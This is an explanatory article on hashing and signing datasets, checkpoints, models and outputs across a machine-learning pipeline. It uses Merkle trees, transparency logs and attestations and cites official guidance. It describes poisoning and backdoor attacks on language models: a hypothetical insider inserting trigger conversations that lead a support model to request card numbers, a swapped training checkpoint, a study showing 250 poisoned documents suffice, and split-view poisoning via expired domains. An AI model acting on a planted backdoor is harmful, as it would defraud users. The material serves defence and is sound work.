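# Hashing and signing across the machine-learning lifecycle: data, checkpoints, models and outputs

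## What do a hash and a signature prove about a machine-learning artefact?

A cryptographic hash, or digest, is a short fixed-length value computed from a file. In practice, changing any bit of the file changes the hash. A signature is a value that someone makes with a private key, and it lets anyone with the matching public key check who approved a given digest. Software publishers have long signed their programs, and some publishers of machine-learning models now sign the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

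The weights come at the end of a long pipeline, though, and each step reads and writes files that somebody could alter or swap. An artefact is anything stored that the pipeline reads or writes, such as a dataset, code, a configuration, a model, an evaluation report or an output. A pipeline's coverage is the set of artefacts and steps that its operators hash and sign. How far coverage should extend beyond the finished weights depends first on what a hash and a signature can establish.

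### From raw data to answers

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a machine-learning supply chain that runs from collecting and preparing data through training and evaluation to deployment, often with a different party at each step. For example, a company that wants a model to answer its customers' support questions might download an open model with 8 billion parameters, M0, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the company's own data.

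| Step | What the step reads | What the step writes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The support system's archive | Raw conversations, D0 |
| Cleaning | D0, cleaning code | Cleaned conversations, D1 |
| Tokenising | D1, M0's tokeniser | The same text as integer codes, D2 |
| Fine-tuning | M0, D2, training code, configuration | Checkpoints C1 to C10, final model M1 |
| Quantising | M1, conversion code | 4-bit version, Q1 |
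| Evaluation | M1, test questions | Evaluation report, E1 |
| Serving | Q1, a customer's question | An answer |

A checkpoint is a saved state of training. It contains the weights and, if training is to resume exactly, the optimiser state, the position in the data and the random state. Quantising stores each weight in fewer bits. M0 and M1, at 16 bits per weight, take up about 16 gigabytes each, and Q1, at 4 bits, takes up about 4. D1, D2 and the ten checkpoints are intermediate artefacts, which the company makes and uses inside the pipeline and would not normally release, and the customer sees only the answers.

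### What a matching digest establishes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves hash algorithms for government use. One of them, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved algorithm should have, and each blocks a different attack.

Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to an input that produces it. The company can therefore publish the digest of D0 today and show D0 next year to an auditor, who can confirm that the data has not changed. A digest used this way is a commitment, and it hides the data only if outsiders cannot guess the data. If the company publishes the digest of a single message, anyone can hash a guess such as "Where is my order?" and check whether the digests match.

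Second-preimage resistance means that, given an existing file, an attacker cannot feasibly find a different file with the same digest, so the digest of a swapped or edited model won't match the original's. Collision resistance is the stronger requirement that nobody can feasibly find *any* two different files that share a digest. It matters when the attacker writes both files. A dishonest supplier who could make collisions could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, get the first approved and deliver the second.

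Collisions are easier to find than second preimages, because any matching pair will do. NIST puts SHA-256's collision resistance at 128 bits, half the length of its output, so an attacker would need on the order of 2^128 attempts. Its second-preimage resistance is 256 bits minus an amount that grows with the length of the file. For a 16-gigabyte model that amount is about 28 bits, which leaves 228, still infeasible to attack. Such ratings can fall, as happened with the older SHA-1, which NIST disallowed for digital signatures at the end of 2013, partly because of a published attack.

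Hashes and signatures cover a file's bytes, so if the company saves M1 again in another file format, the digest changes even though the weights are equal. Nobody can tell by comparing the digests of M1 and Q1 that one model came from the other. An unsigned digest also doesn't show who produced it, and anyone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the digest printed next to it.

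### What a signature adds

A signature ties the digest to a key. The procedure in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) is short:

1. The signer hashes the file and feeds the digest and a private key into the signing algorithm, which produces the signature.
2. The recipient hashes the file again with the same hash function.
3. The recipient runs the verification algorithm on the new digest, the signature and the signer's public key. It fails if the file has changed or if a different private key made the signature.

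The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signer made it, a property NIST calls non-repudiation. These guarantees depend on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies the company's key can sign a doctored M1, and the check will pass.

The recipient also needs to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, has signers log in through an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub, then issues a short-lived certificate that binds a new key to that account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that, if Sigstore itself is sound, a valid signature shows that its maker had logged in under that identity at the time of signing. The signature does not show whether that person was the account's rightful owner.

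Signature algorithms rely on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve, and that assumption is under some strain. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The US National Security Agency has told operators of national security systems to re-sign their software with newer algorithms, as iTnews reported in *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The agency's list specifies ML-DSA-87 for signatures and keeps SHA-384 and SHA-512 for hashing, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. A company that has kept reliable digests of its artefacts can therefore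 sign those digests with a new algorithm without rereading terabytes of files, provided that its hash algorithm is still acceptable.

### Manifests and Merkle trees

A model usually consists of several files, such as we/weight shards, a configuration and a tokeniser. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends that the producer sign a single manifest, which lists the files and the hash of each, instead of signing every file separately. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification defines one such format. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list. Hashing each file separately lets the work run in parallel, and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those. The verifier also has to look for files that aren't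 in the manifest, since checking only the listed files would miss one that an attacker has added to the folder.

A list works well for a dozen files. For a dataset of a million conversations it becomes a large object in its own right, and a person who wants to check one conversation needs all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. It is a tree of hashes whose single root stands for all the items and allows one item to be checked without the rest. With four records, r1 to r4, it looks like this:

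```
            root
           /    \
        h12      h34
        / \      / \
      h1   h2  h3   h4
      |    |   |    |
      r1   r2  r3   r4
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact construction. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes:

- h1 = H(0x00 ‖ r1), and likewise for h2, h3 and h4
- h12 = H(0x01 ‖ h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(0x01 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
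- root = H(0x01 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)

Suppose the company has signed the root, and an auditor holding r1 wants to confirm that the record is in the dataset. The company sends two digests, h2 and h34, which together form the inclusion proof. The auditor computes h1 from r1, combines it with h2 to get h12, combines that with h34 and compares the result with the signed root. The auditor never sees r2, r3 or r4. For a million records, the proof is only 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

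Without the prefixes 0x00 and 0x01, a list of two records, h1 ‖ h2 and h3 ‖ h4, would have the same root as the original four, and a single signed root would fit two different datasets. The root also depends on the order of the records, so swapping r1 and r2 changes it. Set hashes, a different construction, can ignore order.

An inclusion proof shows only that a particular record is in the tree, so an auditor who has checked a thousand harmless conversations has not ruled out a poisoned one among the rest.

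### Attestations and the three kinds of claim

A raw signature over M1's digest could mean "we made this", "we tested this" or "this is fit for medical use", so the signer and verifier must agree on its meaning beforehand. *Software attestations*, from the software supply-chain security framework SLSA, makes this point. An attestation puts the meaning inside the signed text. In the widely used format defined by in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the signed statement has a subject (the artefact's name and digest), a predicate type (the kind of statement) and a predicate (the content). The company could use the same key to sign one statement about how it made M1 and another about M1's test score.

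CoSAI sorts the claims a producer can make in this way into three kinds, each ending with the phrase "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced the model. Provenance is the record of the inputs, steps and parties behind an artefact. A property claim can be about anything else, such as a benchmark score. The three kinds differ considerably in how easily someone else could detect a false claim.

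| Kind of claim | Example for M1 | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | M1 has this digest | Hash the file and compare: cheap and conclusive |
| Provenance | The company made M1 by fine-tuning M0 on D2 with this code | Repeat the training, or rely on other evidence about the run |
| Property | M1 reached this score on these test questions | Run the test again, given M1 and the questions |

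CoSAI takes this way of thinking from the claimant model, a method for designing systems that others can check. For every claim, transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* asks who makes it, who believes it and acts on it, and who can verify it and catch false claimants. The last question is hard to answer for provenance, because a customer who receives a signed statement that M1 came from D2 usually has neither D2 nor the computing power to repeat the training.

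### Transparency logs

Someone who steals a signing key can send a doctored model to a single victim, and the signature will verify without the key's owner knowing. A transparency log, an append-only record of signatures in which later changes can be detected, makes this harder. Sigstore tells verifiers to accept an artefact only if its hash, signature and certificate appear in the log. The thief therefore has to record the signature in the log, where the owner can find it and see that nobody in the company made it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that monitors the log for software maintainers and notifies them of new signatures connected with their packages.

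The log is itself a Merkle tree, so outsiders can check that its operator only adds to it. Say a log has grown from four entries to seven. A monitor who kept the old root needs one more digest, which covers the three new entries. The monitor hashes the two together, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof. A log entry also works as a timestamp. Sigstore's *Security model* describes an entry in its log, Rekor, as one party's attestation that a piece of data existed before a certain time.

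Logs let people detect misuse but do not prevent it, and Sigstore acknowledges that misbehaviour might go unnoticed if no third party monitors the logs. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to the victim and another to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem outside their protocol and conclude that clients must treat each log as a trusted third party. Monitors can reduce the risk of conflicting versions by comparing the roots they have received.

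### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature does not prove that an artefact's content is good. If D1 contains poisoned conversations, the company can still hash and sign it correctly, and every later check will pass as long as D1 is unchanged. Sigstore states that its signatures do not guarantee that an artefact is "good", or even that the signer should have signed it. A verifier therefore needs a policy that lists which identities may sign which artefacts. Without one, a tampered M1 with a stranger's valid signature would pass verification. A signature also does not show that an artefact is current, so an old version of M1 with a known flaw will still verify.

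A valid signature does not prove that the signer is honest. A company could sign an evaluation report with invented scores, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it writes that once a consumer trusts an identity and the signature is valid, the consumer can believe the information in the claim. If the scores turn out to be false, the signature is evidence that the company vouched for them, so the company cannot easily disown them and the consumer can stop trusting its other claims. This evidence is much more useful when the signer has a reputation to lose than when the signer is an account opened last week.

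A signature can be used to detect only changes made after signing. Suppose fine-tuning ends on Monday, an insider edits the weights on Wednesday, and the company signs M1 on Friday. The signature is valid, but it protects the edited file. CoSAI draws the same distinction between a claim made at the end of training and one made at publication. It advises signing as early as possible and adding a second attestation at publication.

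The same reasoning applies to the data and code that went into the model. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) is an early proposal to cover them. It describes a system that uses hashes and signed manifests to authenticate datasets, software and models together. Its threat model assumes that the computers and tools doing the work are secure, so it excludes an attacker who controls the training machine.

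## Why sign more than the final weights?

A company that signs only M1 still protects the model on its way from the company's servers to the user's machine. Suppose the company publishes M1 on a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models, and a bank downloads it. The hub, a mirror site and the bank's file server each hold a copy that somebody could swap or edit. The bank checks its copy against the signed manifest and rejects it if a single byte differs. This works even if the hub's operator is dishonest, because the operator does not have the company's private key. CoSAI describes the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model as "completely eliminated".

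That is true for a careful bank, but a bank that also accepts unsigned models gains much less, because an attacker at the hub can swap the file and delete the signature. A copy that passed the check at download can also change later on the bank's server, so CoSAI advises checking again just before loading the model into memory. The company needs the same protection for M0, which it downloaded from someone else.

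### Five failures that leave the signature valid

This protection covers one set of files from the moment they are signed. Each of the following failures happens before signing or affects a different file, so M1's signature still verifies.

Suppose the company finishes cleaning its data on Tuesday and starts tokenising on Thursday. On Wednesday somebody with write access to the storage adds 300 conversations to D1. In each of them the customer uses the same odd phrase, and the support agent replies by asking for a card number. The tokenising job converts the altered D1 as usual. M1 learns a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and the company signs M1.

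An attacker can also tamper with the model partway through training. If the run pauses after the fifth of its ten checkpoints, the attacker can replace the stored checkpoint, C5, with a file whose weights have the same shapes but contain a backdoor. The training program loads that file when the run resumes. The second half of the run may weaken the backdoor or leave it intact.

An insider who edits M1 after training ends but before the company signs gets the company's own signature on the edited weights.

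Q1 is a different file from M1, so M1's signature does not cover it. Even if the company converts a genuine M1 correctly, someone could alter Q1 on its way to the serving machines. M1's signature would still be valid, even though customers would be using the altered Q1.

The evaluation report, E1, can be wrong even without an attacker. For example, an engineer might test C9 because M1 isn't ready, and someone might then copy the score into E1 without rerunning the test on M1. Even if E1 is correct, it describes M1, but customers get their answers from Q1, which may behave differently.

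| Failure | Signed record that would reveal it | When no record would |
|---|---|---|
| D1 altered before training | D1's digest, which the cleaning job signs when it finishes and the tokenising job checks before it starts | The poison was already in D0, or the cleaning code added it |
| C5 replaced during a pause | C5's digest, which the training job signs when it saves the file and checks before it resumes | The attacker controls the training machine, which then saves and signs a bad C5 |
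| M1 edited before signing | M1's digest, which the training job signs as it ends and the release team compares with the file it is about to publish | The attacker has the training job's key, or changes the weights in memory before the job saves them |
| Q1 altered after conversion | Q1's digest, which the conversion job signs and the serving machine checks before loading | The conversion code itself makes the change |
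| E1 describes a different model | A signed E1 that includes the digest of the model under test | The tester enters M1's digest but tests another model |

The records in the middle column help only if a person or program compares the files against them. If C5's digest is archived but the training program never reads it, the run resumes from the wrong file, and the company finds out months later or not at all.

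More signatures won't help with most of the cases in the right-hand column, because the artefact is already bad when the job hashes it or the signer states something false. But signing more artefacts does reduce the number of people who can carry out an attack. If the company signs only M1, anyone who could write to its storage between collection and release could have changed the result. If each job signs what it writes and the next job checks it, an attacker has to supply bad data at the start, compromise one of the jobs or steal a key. Far fewer people can do the last two, although they include the company's most trusted engineers.

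### An insider at ByteDance

The best-known public case of sabotage inside a training pipeline comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, in a statement that Futurism quoted in English. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported that the company sued him the next month, seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. ByteDance, which had dismissed him in August, alleged that he had tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated.

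The more dramatic details are much less certain. The South China Morning Post reported that social media posts described a disrupted cluster of more than 8,000 H100 processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the loss figure exaggerated but gave no figure of its own, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The story that the intern used malware from Hugging Face, a large model hub, comes from online rumour, according to Yicai.

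Accounts of the target also differ. In October ByteDance said that its large models were unaffected. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), which relies on a Chinese state-owned legal newspaper, says the lawsuit alleges an attack on the company's infrastructure for training large language models. Both could be true if the research project shared that infrastructure, but the reports don't establish whether it did. Most of the detail comes from ByteDance, which is a party to the lawsuit.

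The case is reasonable evidence that someone with ordinary access can interfere with training over weeks. None of these reports mentions a backdoor or says that a sabotaged model reached customers, so the case is not evidence of a backdoor.

It is also unclear how much signed records would have helped. A signature on finished weights would not have helped in June, when the project was still in training. A check that allowed training jobs to run only code whose digest matched a reviewed and signed version would have stopped the next job if the intern edited files without review. If he was entitled to approve the code himself, the job would have run, but the record would have shown who approved the change, which is at least useful in a lawsuit. If he interfered with programs that were already running, checking the digest of the code on disk would not have detected it.

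### Poison that arrives before the first hash

The ByteDance case concerns code, while the most important recent result on data shows how little poisoned data an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

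A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest dataset, which had 260 billion tokens. These experiments suggest that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, whereas earlier work had generally assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grew. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

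The result has limits. The experiments tested for gibberish, which is easy to measure and far less dangerous than a model that writes insecure code when triggered. They also stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the leading models may behave differently. Even so, a company can't assume that a large dataset will dilute the poisoned data.

Hashing poisoned data does not detect the poison, and reading samples of the data is not much better. If 250 of the company's million conversations contain a backdoor and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 250 is about 22 per cent, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

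A hash is much more useful against poison added after signing, because even 250 extra conversations among a million would change D1's digest.

If training data was poisoned from the start, digests let the company identify exactly what data it used and find the affected models later. Suppose that in March a researcher shows that a batch of 40,000 support conversations from one supplier contains a backdoor. By then the company has trained six models on different mixtures of data. If it kept the digests of the individual conversations in each training set, under a signed Merkle root, and recorded which set it used to train each model, it can look up the batch and find that M1 and two other models were trained on it. It withdraws those three and keeps the rest running. Without such records, it has to rely on engineers' memories and on files that may have changed since training, and the safe choice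 is to withdraw all six.

The lookup matches only exact bytes. If the cleaning step removed a customer's name from a conversation, that conversation has one digest in D0 and another in D1. The company therefore needs records of both datasets and a record linking each raw conversation to its cleaned version.

### What official and industry guidance covers

Official guidance differs considerably in how much of the pipeline it covers. The UK government intended its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The resulting standard, *EN 304 223* (2025), keeps almost the same wording. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national versions.

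Both documents state that developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, so that recipients can verify the components' authenticity. The provision does not mention signatures, although an attacker who replaces a file can often replace its unsigned hash too.

For public training data, both documents require a description instead of a hash. Developers must record how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they used it in the model. The recommended minimum is the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection. The stated reason is that discovery of poisoned data "is likely to occur after training (if at all)", as in the March scenario above. An address and a date narrow the search, but they don't identify the exact content collected, because pages change and an attacker can buy an expired web domain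 and serve new content from the old address. Recording a digest with each address would let the developer show later which version of the page it had stored.

The two documents also recommend logging changes to a model's settings, including its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. A record of the weights cannot show these changes. If someone adds "always recommend our premium plan" to the system prompt, customers get different answers even though M1 and Q1 are unchanged.

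*AI Data Security* goes much further on data. The US National Security Agency issued it in May 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends quantum-resistant signatures on the datasets that organisations use for training, fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback (using people's ratings of a model's answers to train it). Organisations should sign the original data, and whoever changes it later should sign the revised version. Organisations should also sign outside datasets when they receive them, and keep an append-only ledger of changes so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected.

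Human feedback changes the weights just as other training data does, and someone who can edit the ratings can change which answers the model learns to prefer. It is easy to overlook because it looks less like a dataset than documents do. The NSA's signing advice would expose the altered D1, but because it concerns data, it would do little against a swapped C5 or Q1.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide to supply-chain risks produced by agencies from eight countries. The guide recommends hashes and signatures for data, models and software, but warns that these checks verify a dataset only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. For that problem it suggests lineage tracking, a record of every change since the data's creation, which it describes as still under development. It also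 warns that comparing a model's behaviour with reference results is invalid if someone has altered those results. The company should therefore protect the test questions and the earlier results behind E1 as well as E1 itself.

A bill of materials is a structured list of a system's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for AI bills of materials. They include a hash for each model and dataset, and a signature from whoever compiled the list. They also include fields for a dataset's origin and processing steps and for the model that a developer fine-tuned, but no separate hash field for checkpoints or evaluation reports. The working group treats its list as an addition to ordinary software bills of materials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that the 2026 update to those adds hashes for software components.

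C2PA is the industry group behind a standard for signed labels on images and video. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same kind of label to datasets, software, models and outputs.

CoSAI, which concentrates on models, describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, a producer treats the model as an opaque file and ties its bytes to the producer's identity. If the company does this only for M1, it catches none of the five failures. CoSAI also tells producers to sign every derived model, including quantised versions, which would catch the altered Q1. Level 2 adds verifiable links between a model and its dependencies, so a customer can trace Q1 back to M1 and M0. If the links include datasets, the customer could also detect an altered D1.

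Level 3 adds structured statements about how the producer made the model and what properties it has, along with automatic policy checks at different phases of development. An E1 that names the wrong model would fail such a check, as would an M1 whose digest changed between the end of training and release. CoSAI's short descriptions don't specify which intermediate artefacts each level must include, so two companies could both claim level 3 with quite different coverage.

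### The case for signing only the release

A company might still reasonably decide to sign only the files it releases. Most people who use a model download it, and the download is the part they can check. The bank has no copy of D1, so it could do little with a digest of it. HITRUST, which publishes a security framework, requires organisations to check hashes or signatures on downloaded models, software packages, datasets and tools before using them.

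Public evidence of attacks is also stronger at this end of the lifecycle. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes software that monitored more than 705,000 models on a mirror of Hugging Face and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. NCSC-NZ's guide states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name a victim.

The 91 models are weaker support for this argument than they seem. Each one contains code that runs on the user's computer when the model loads, and an attacker who uploads such a model from a new account can sign it too. The bank therefore also needs a list of publishers it trusts and file formats that can't run code.

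The bank also benefits from a record of D1, even without its own copy. The company checks D1's digest before training, so the model the bank receives is less likely to contain a backdoor. If someone later finds poisoned data, the bank can ask whether M1 is affected, and the company can answer from its records.

A stronger argument for narrow coverage is that extra signatures add little protection when one person controls all the keys. Suppose one administrator holds the keys for cleaning, training, conversion and release. If that administrator turns dishonest, or an attacker takes over the account, either one can sign an altered D1, a replaced C5 and an edited M1, and every check will pass.

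The company can respond by separating the keys, so that no one on the release team can use the training job's key and the training job can't use the release team's. CoSAI notes that attackers who want to hide their involvement would then have to compromise several parties, such as the machines that produce the model and the system that issues signing certificates. Separating the keys is harder for a team of three than for a large company, because the same people tend to run everything.

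Early records have some value even when one person holds every key, if the company sends them to a transparency log outside that person's control. An administrator who turns dishonest in September can't secretly replace the digest of D1 that the company logged in July. Extra records also help against people without keys, such as a contractor with storage access, and against honest mistakes like the wrong score in E1.

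Partial records can also mislead people. A customer who reads that the company signs its training data may wrongly conclude that the data is clean. An attacker who learns that the company checks D1 and M1 but not C5 will target C5. The company would then have a backdoor in its model despite keeping two sets of records, and it would trust that model more than before.

The second half of that objection is correct, so a company should choose what to sign by asking where an attacker would go next. The first half also applies to narrow coverage, because a signature on M1 alone is a partial record that customers can just as easily misread as a sign that the model is safe.

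It helps to state the gaps in the record. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells anyone who compiles a list without access to the model file to mark the hash as unknown. CoSAI expects some suppliers to provide only basic signatures and recommends systems that keep whatever partial checks are still possible. The company could follow both by publishing a statement with M1 that lists D1, M1 and Q1 as signed and checked, and C1 to C10 as unrecorded.

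## How are training data and other inputs hashed and signed?

When the company states that it has signed D1, it may have signed a web address, one digest of the whole dataset or a digest of every conversation in it. These records detect different changes. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google, 2024) listed the choice among the questions the industry still had to settle. A developer could commit only to a dataset's name or to each example in it. Committing to each example would let the developer say whether it had used a particular item, but the record would be larger and harder to make.

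### Four levels of detail

Suppose D1's million conversations take up 4 gigabytes, split into 1,000 files (often called shards) of 1,000 conversations each. The company can record D1 at four levels.

| What the company records | What change it detects | Can it show that one conversation was in D1? | Work after one conversation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and date | None | No | None |
| Digest of the whole archive | Any change, but not where | Only by handing over all of D1 | Rehash 4 gigabytes |
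| Digest of each file | Any change, and in which file | Only by handing over the file, with 999 other conversations | Rehash 4 megabytes, re-sign the manifest |
| Digest of each conversation, under a Merkle root | Any change, and in which conversation | Yes, with 20 other digests | Rehash one conversation and the 20 tree nodes above it, re-sign the root |

An archive digest can also fail for a dull reason, such as an engineer compressing the same files again with a newer program.

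Storing one digest per file takes little space. *Croissant Baker*, a tool for describing datasets, processed a hospital database with 886 million rows in 374 files. Digests for that many files fit in 12 kilobytes, while digests for that many rows would take about 28 gigabytes.

A Merkle tree makes it easy to replace a conversation or add one at the end. Removing one from the middle takes more work, because every later conversation moves up a place and the company has to recompute much of the tree. The company can avoid this by leaving a marker in the empty place.

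Even a Merkle proof shows only that a conversation was in D1, and the training program may have skipped it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to help value training data, notes the same limit in its own records. Proving that a conversation was *not* in D1 is harder. If the company sorts the tree by digest, it can show the two neighbouring digests between which the missing one would fall, but the verifier also needs assurance that the whole tree is sorted.

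### What goes into each digest

A digest protects only the bytes it was computed from, and labels are easy to leave out. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a classifier to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 street recordings, then relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars and trained it again. The new model classified 95.7 per cent of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent, because trucks made up less than 3 per cent of the recordings. The 48 changed labels were about a quarter of the roughly 182 truck labels in the training data, so an attack on a common class would need many more.

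The audio files did not change in this experiment, so digests of the audio alone would still have matched. Dahme therefore hashes each recording's identifier, label and file digests together as one leaf of a Merkle tree. If a label changes, the root changes too, and the training program stops before loading any data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing to each leaf.

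The company also needs a fixed rule for turning a record into bytes. Two programs can store the same conversation with its fields in a different order, which gives different digests. Joining fields without a separator can give different records the same digest, because order 12, item 3 and order 1, item 23 both become "123". A written rule for the order, encoding and length of each field prevents both problems. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered Croissant, a common format for describing datasets, as the basis for such a rule.

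### When links outlive their websites

Publishers distribute many image datasets as lists of links and captions, and the user's software downloads the images. Distributing copies would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between the publisher's visit to a website and the user's.

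When a domain name expires, its new owner can serve a different image from the old address. The dataset's list of links stays the same, so a digest of the list still matches, but anyone who downloads the images afterwards gets the new owner's version. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

For about $60 a year, an attacker in 2023 could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each dataset the researchers studied. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, which lists some 400 million. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.6 per cent of the images in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were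 already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. The attack was therefore practical, but the researchers found no signs that anyone had carried it out in the two datasets they checked.

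Dataset maintainers can defend against this by publishing a digest of each image alongside its link. The user's software hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match, so an attacker would have to find a different image with the same digest. Six of the datasets added SHA-256 digests after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the researchers added a digest-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

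Two old datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts examined for each dataset could check them. LAION's earlier digests covered only the link and caption text, so they did not protect the image.

An exact hash check discards a lot of usable data because it also rejects harmless changes. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, for example. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals, so the check would discard the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which gives similar results for similar-looking images, would keep most of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. A company that can legally store its own copies avoids this trade-off because it can hash the images once and never fetch them again.

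Digests don't help if the data is already poisoned when the publisher copies it. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia's regular snapshot would reach a given article and edit the article just beforehand, so that the snapshot included the malicious edit before a volunteer reversed it. They estimated that this could affect 6.5 per cent of English articles, ignoring other defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit. Wikipedia could counter this by holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before hashing and releasing it.

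### What dataset publishers do now

MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's contents, licence and files. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, and large repositories including Hugging Face and Kaggle generate them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a Croissant file with every submission to its dataset tracks, according to *Croissant Baker* (2026).

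Croissant has a field for the SHA-256 digest of each file. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends filling it in for datasets with fixed versions but does not require it. The values entered can also be wrong. One introductory example in the specification contains values half the length of a SHA-256 digest, so no file could match them. The publisher should also sign the Croissant file, so that nobody can swap the digests unnoticed.

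Version 1.1, from January 2026, also lets publishers state the source and processing steps for a dataset, a file or a single record. MLCommons reports that Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, has adopted it.

The question that Chaudhuri and colleagues left open has therefore had two answers so far. Dataset publishers have a common format for file digests, while digests of individual records appear mainly in research prototypes such as Dahme's. This is reasonable for public data, because users who download whole files have little need to prove that one record is in them. The company has more reason to hash individual records, since customers may ask what happened to their conversations.

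### Hashing shuffled data from several providers

Training programs usually shuffle their data, and they often mix records from several providers. A Merkle root depends on the order of the records, so to check the data against the root, the program would have to restore the original order or carry a separate proof for every record.

A set hash ignores order. LtHash, one such design, hashes each record separately and adds up the results:

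LtHash({r1, …, rk}) = h(r1) + … + h(rk) mod q

Each h(r) is a list of numbers, and the lists are added position by position. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. In a toy example, q = 10 and each digest has two numbers.

| Record | Provider | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | A | (3, 7) |
| r2 | B | (8, 5) |
| r3 | A | (4, 9) |
| r4 | B | (6, 2) |

Provider A adds its two digests, gets (7, 16), reduces this to (7, 6) and signs it. Provider B gets (14, 7) and signs (4, 7). The company mixes the records and trains on r4 and r1 first, then on r3 and r2. Its program keeps one running sum per provider:

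- After the first batch, A's sum is (3, 7) and B's is (6, 2).
- After the second, A's sum is (7, 6) and B's is (4, 7), and both match the signed values.

If someone had replaced r2 with a record whose digest was (1, 5), B's sum would have been (7, 7), and the check would have failed. If A later withdraws r3, it subtracts (4, 9) from (7, 6) and gets (3, 7), the digest of r1, without rehashing r1.

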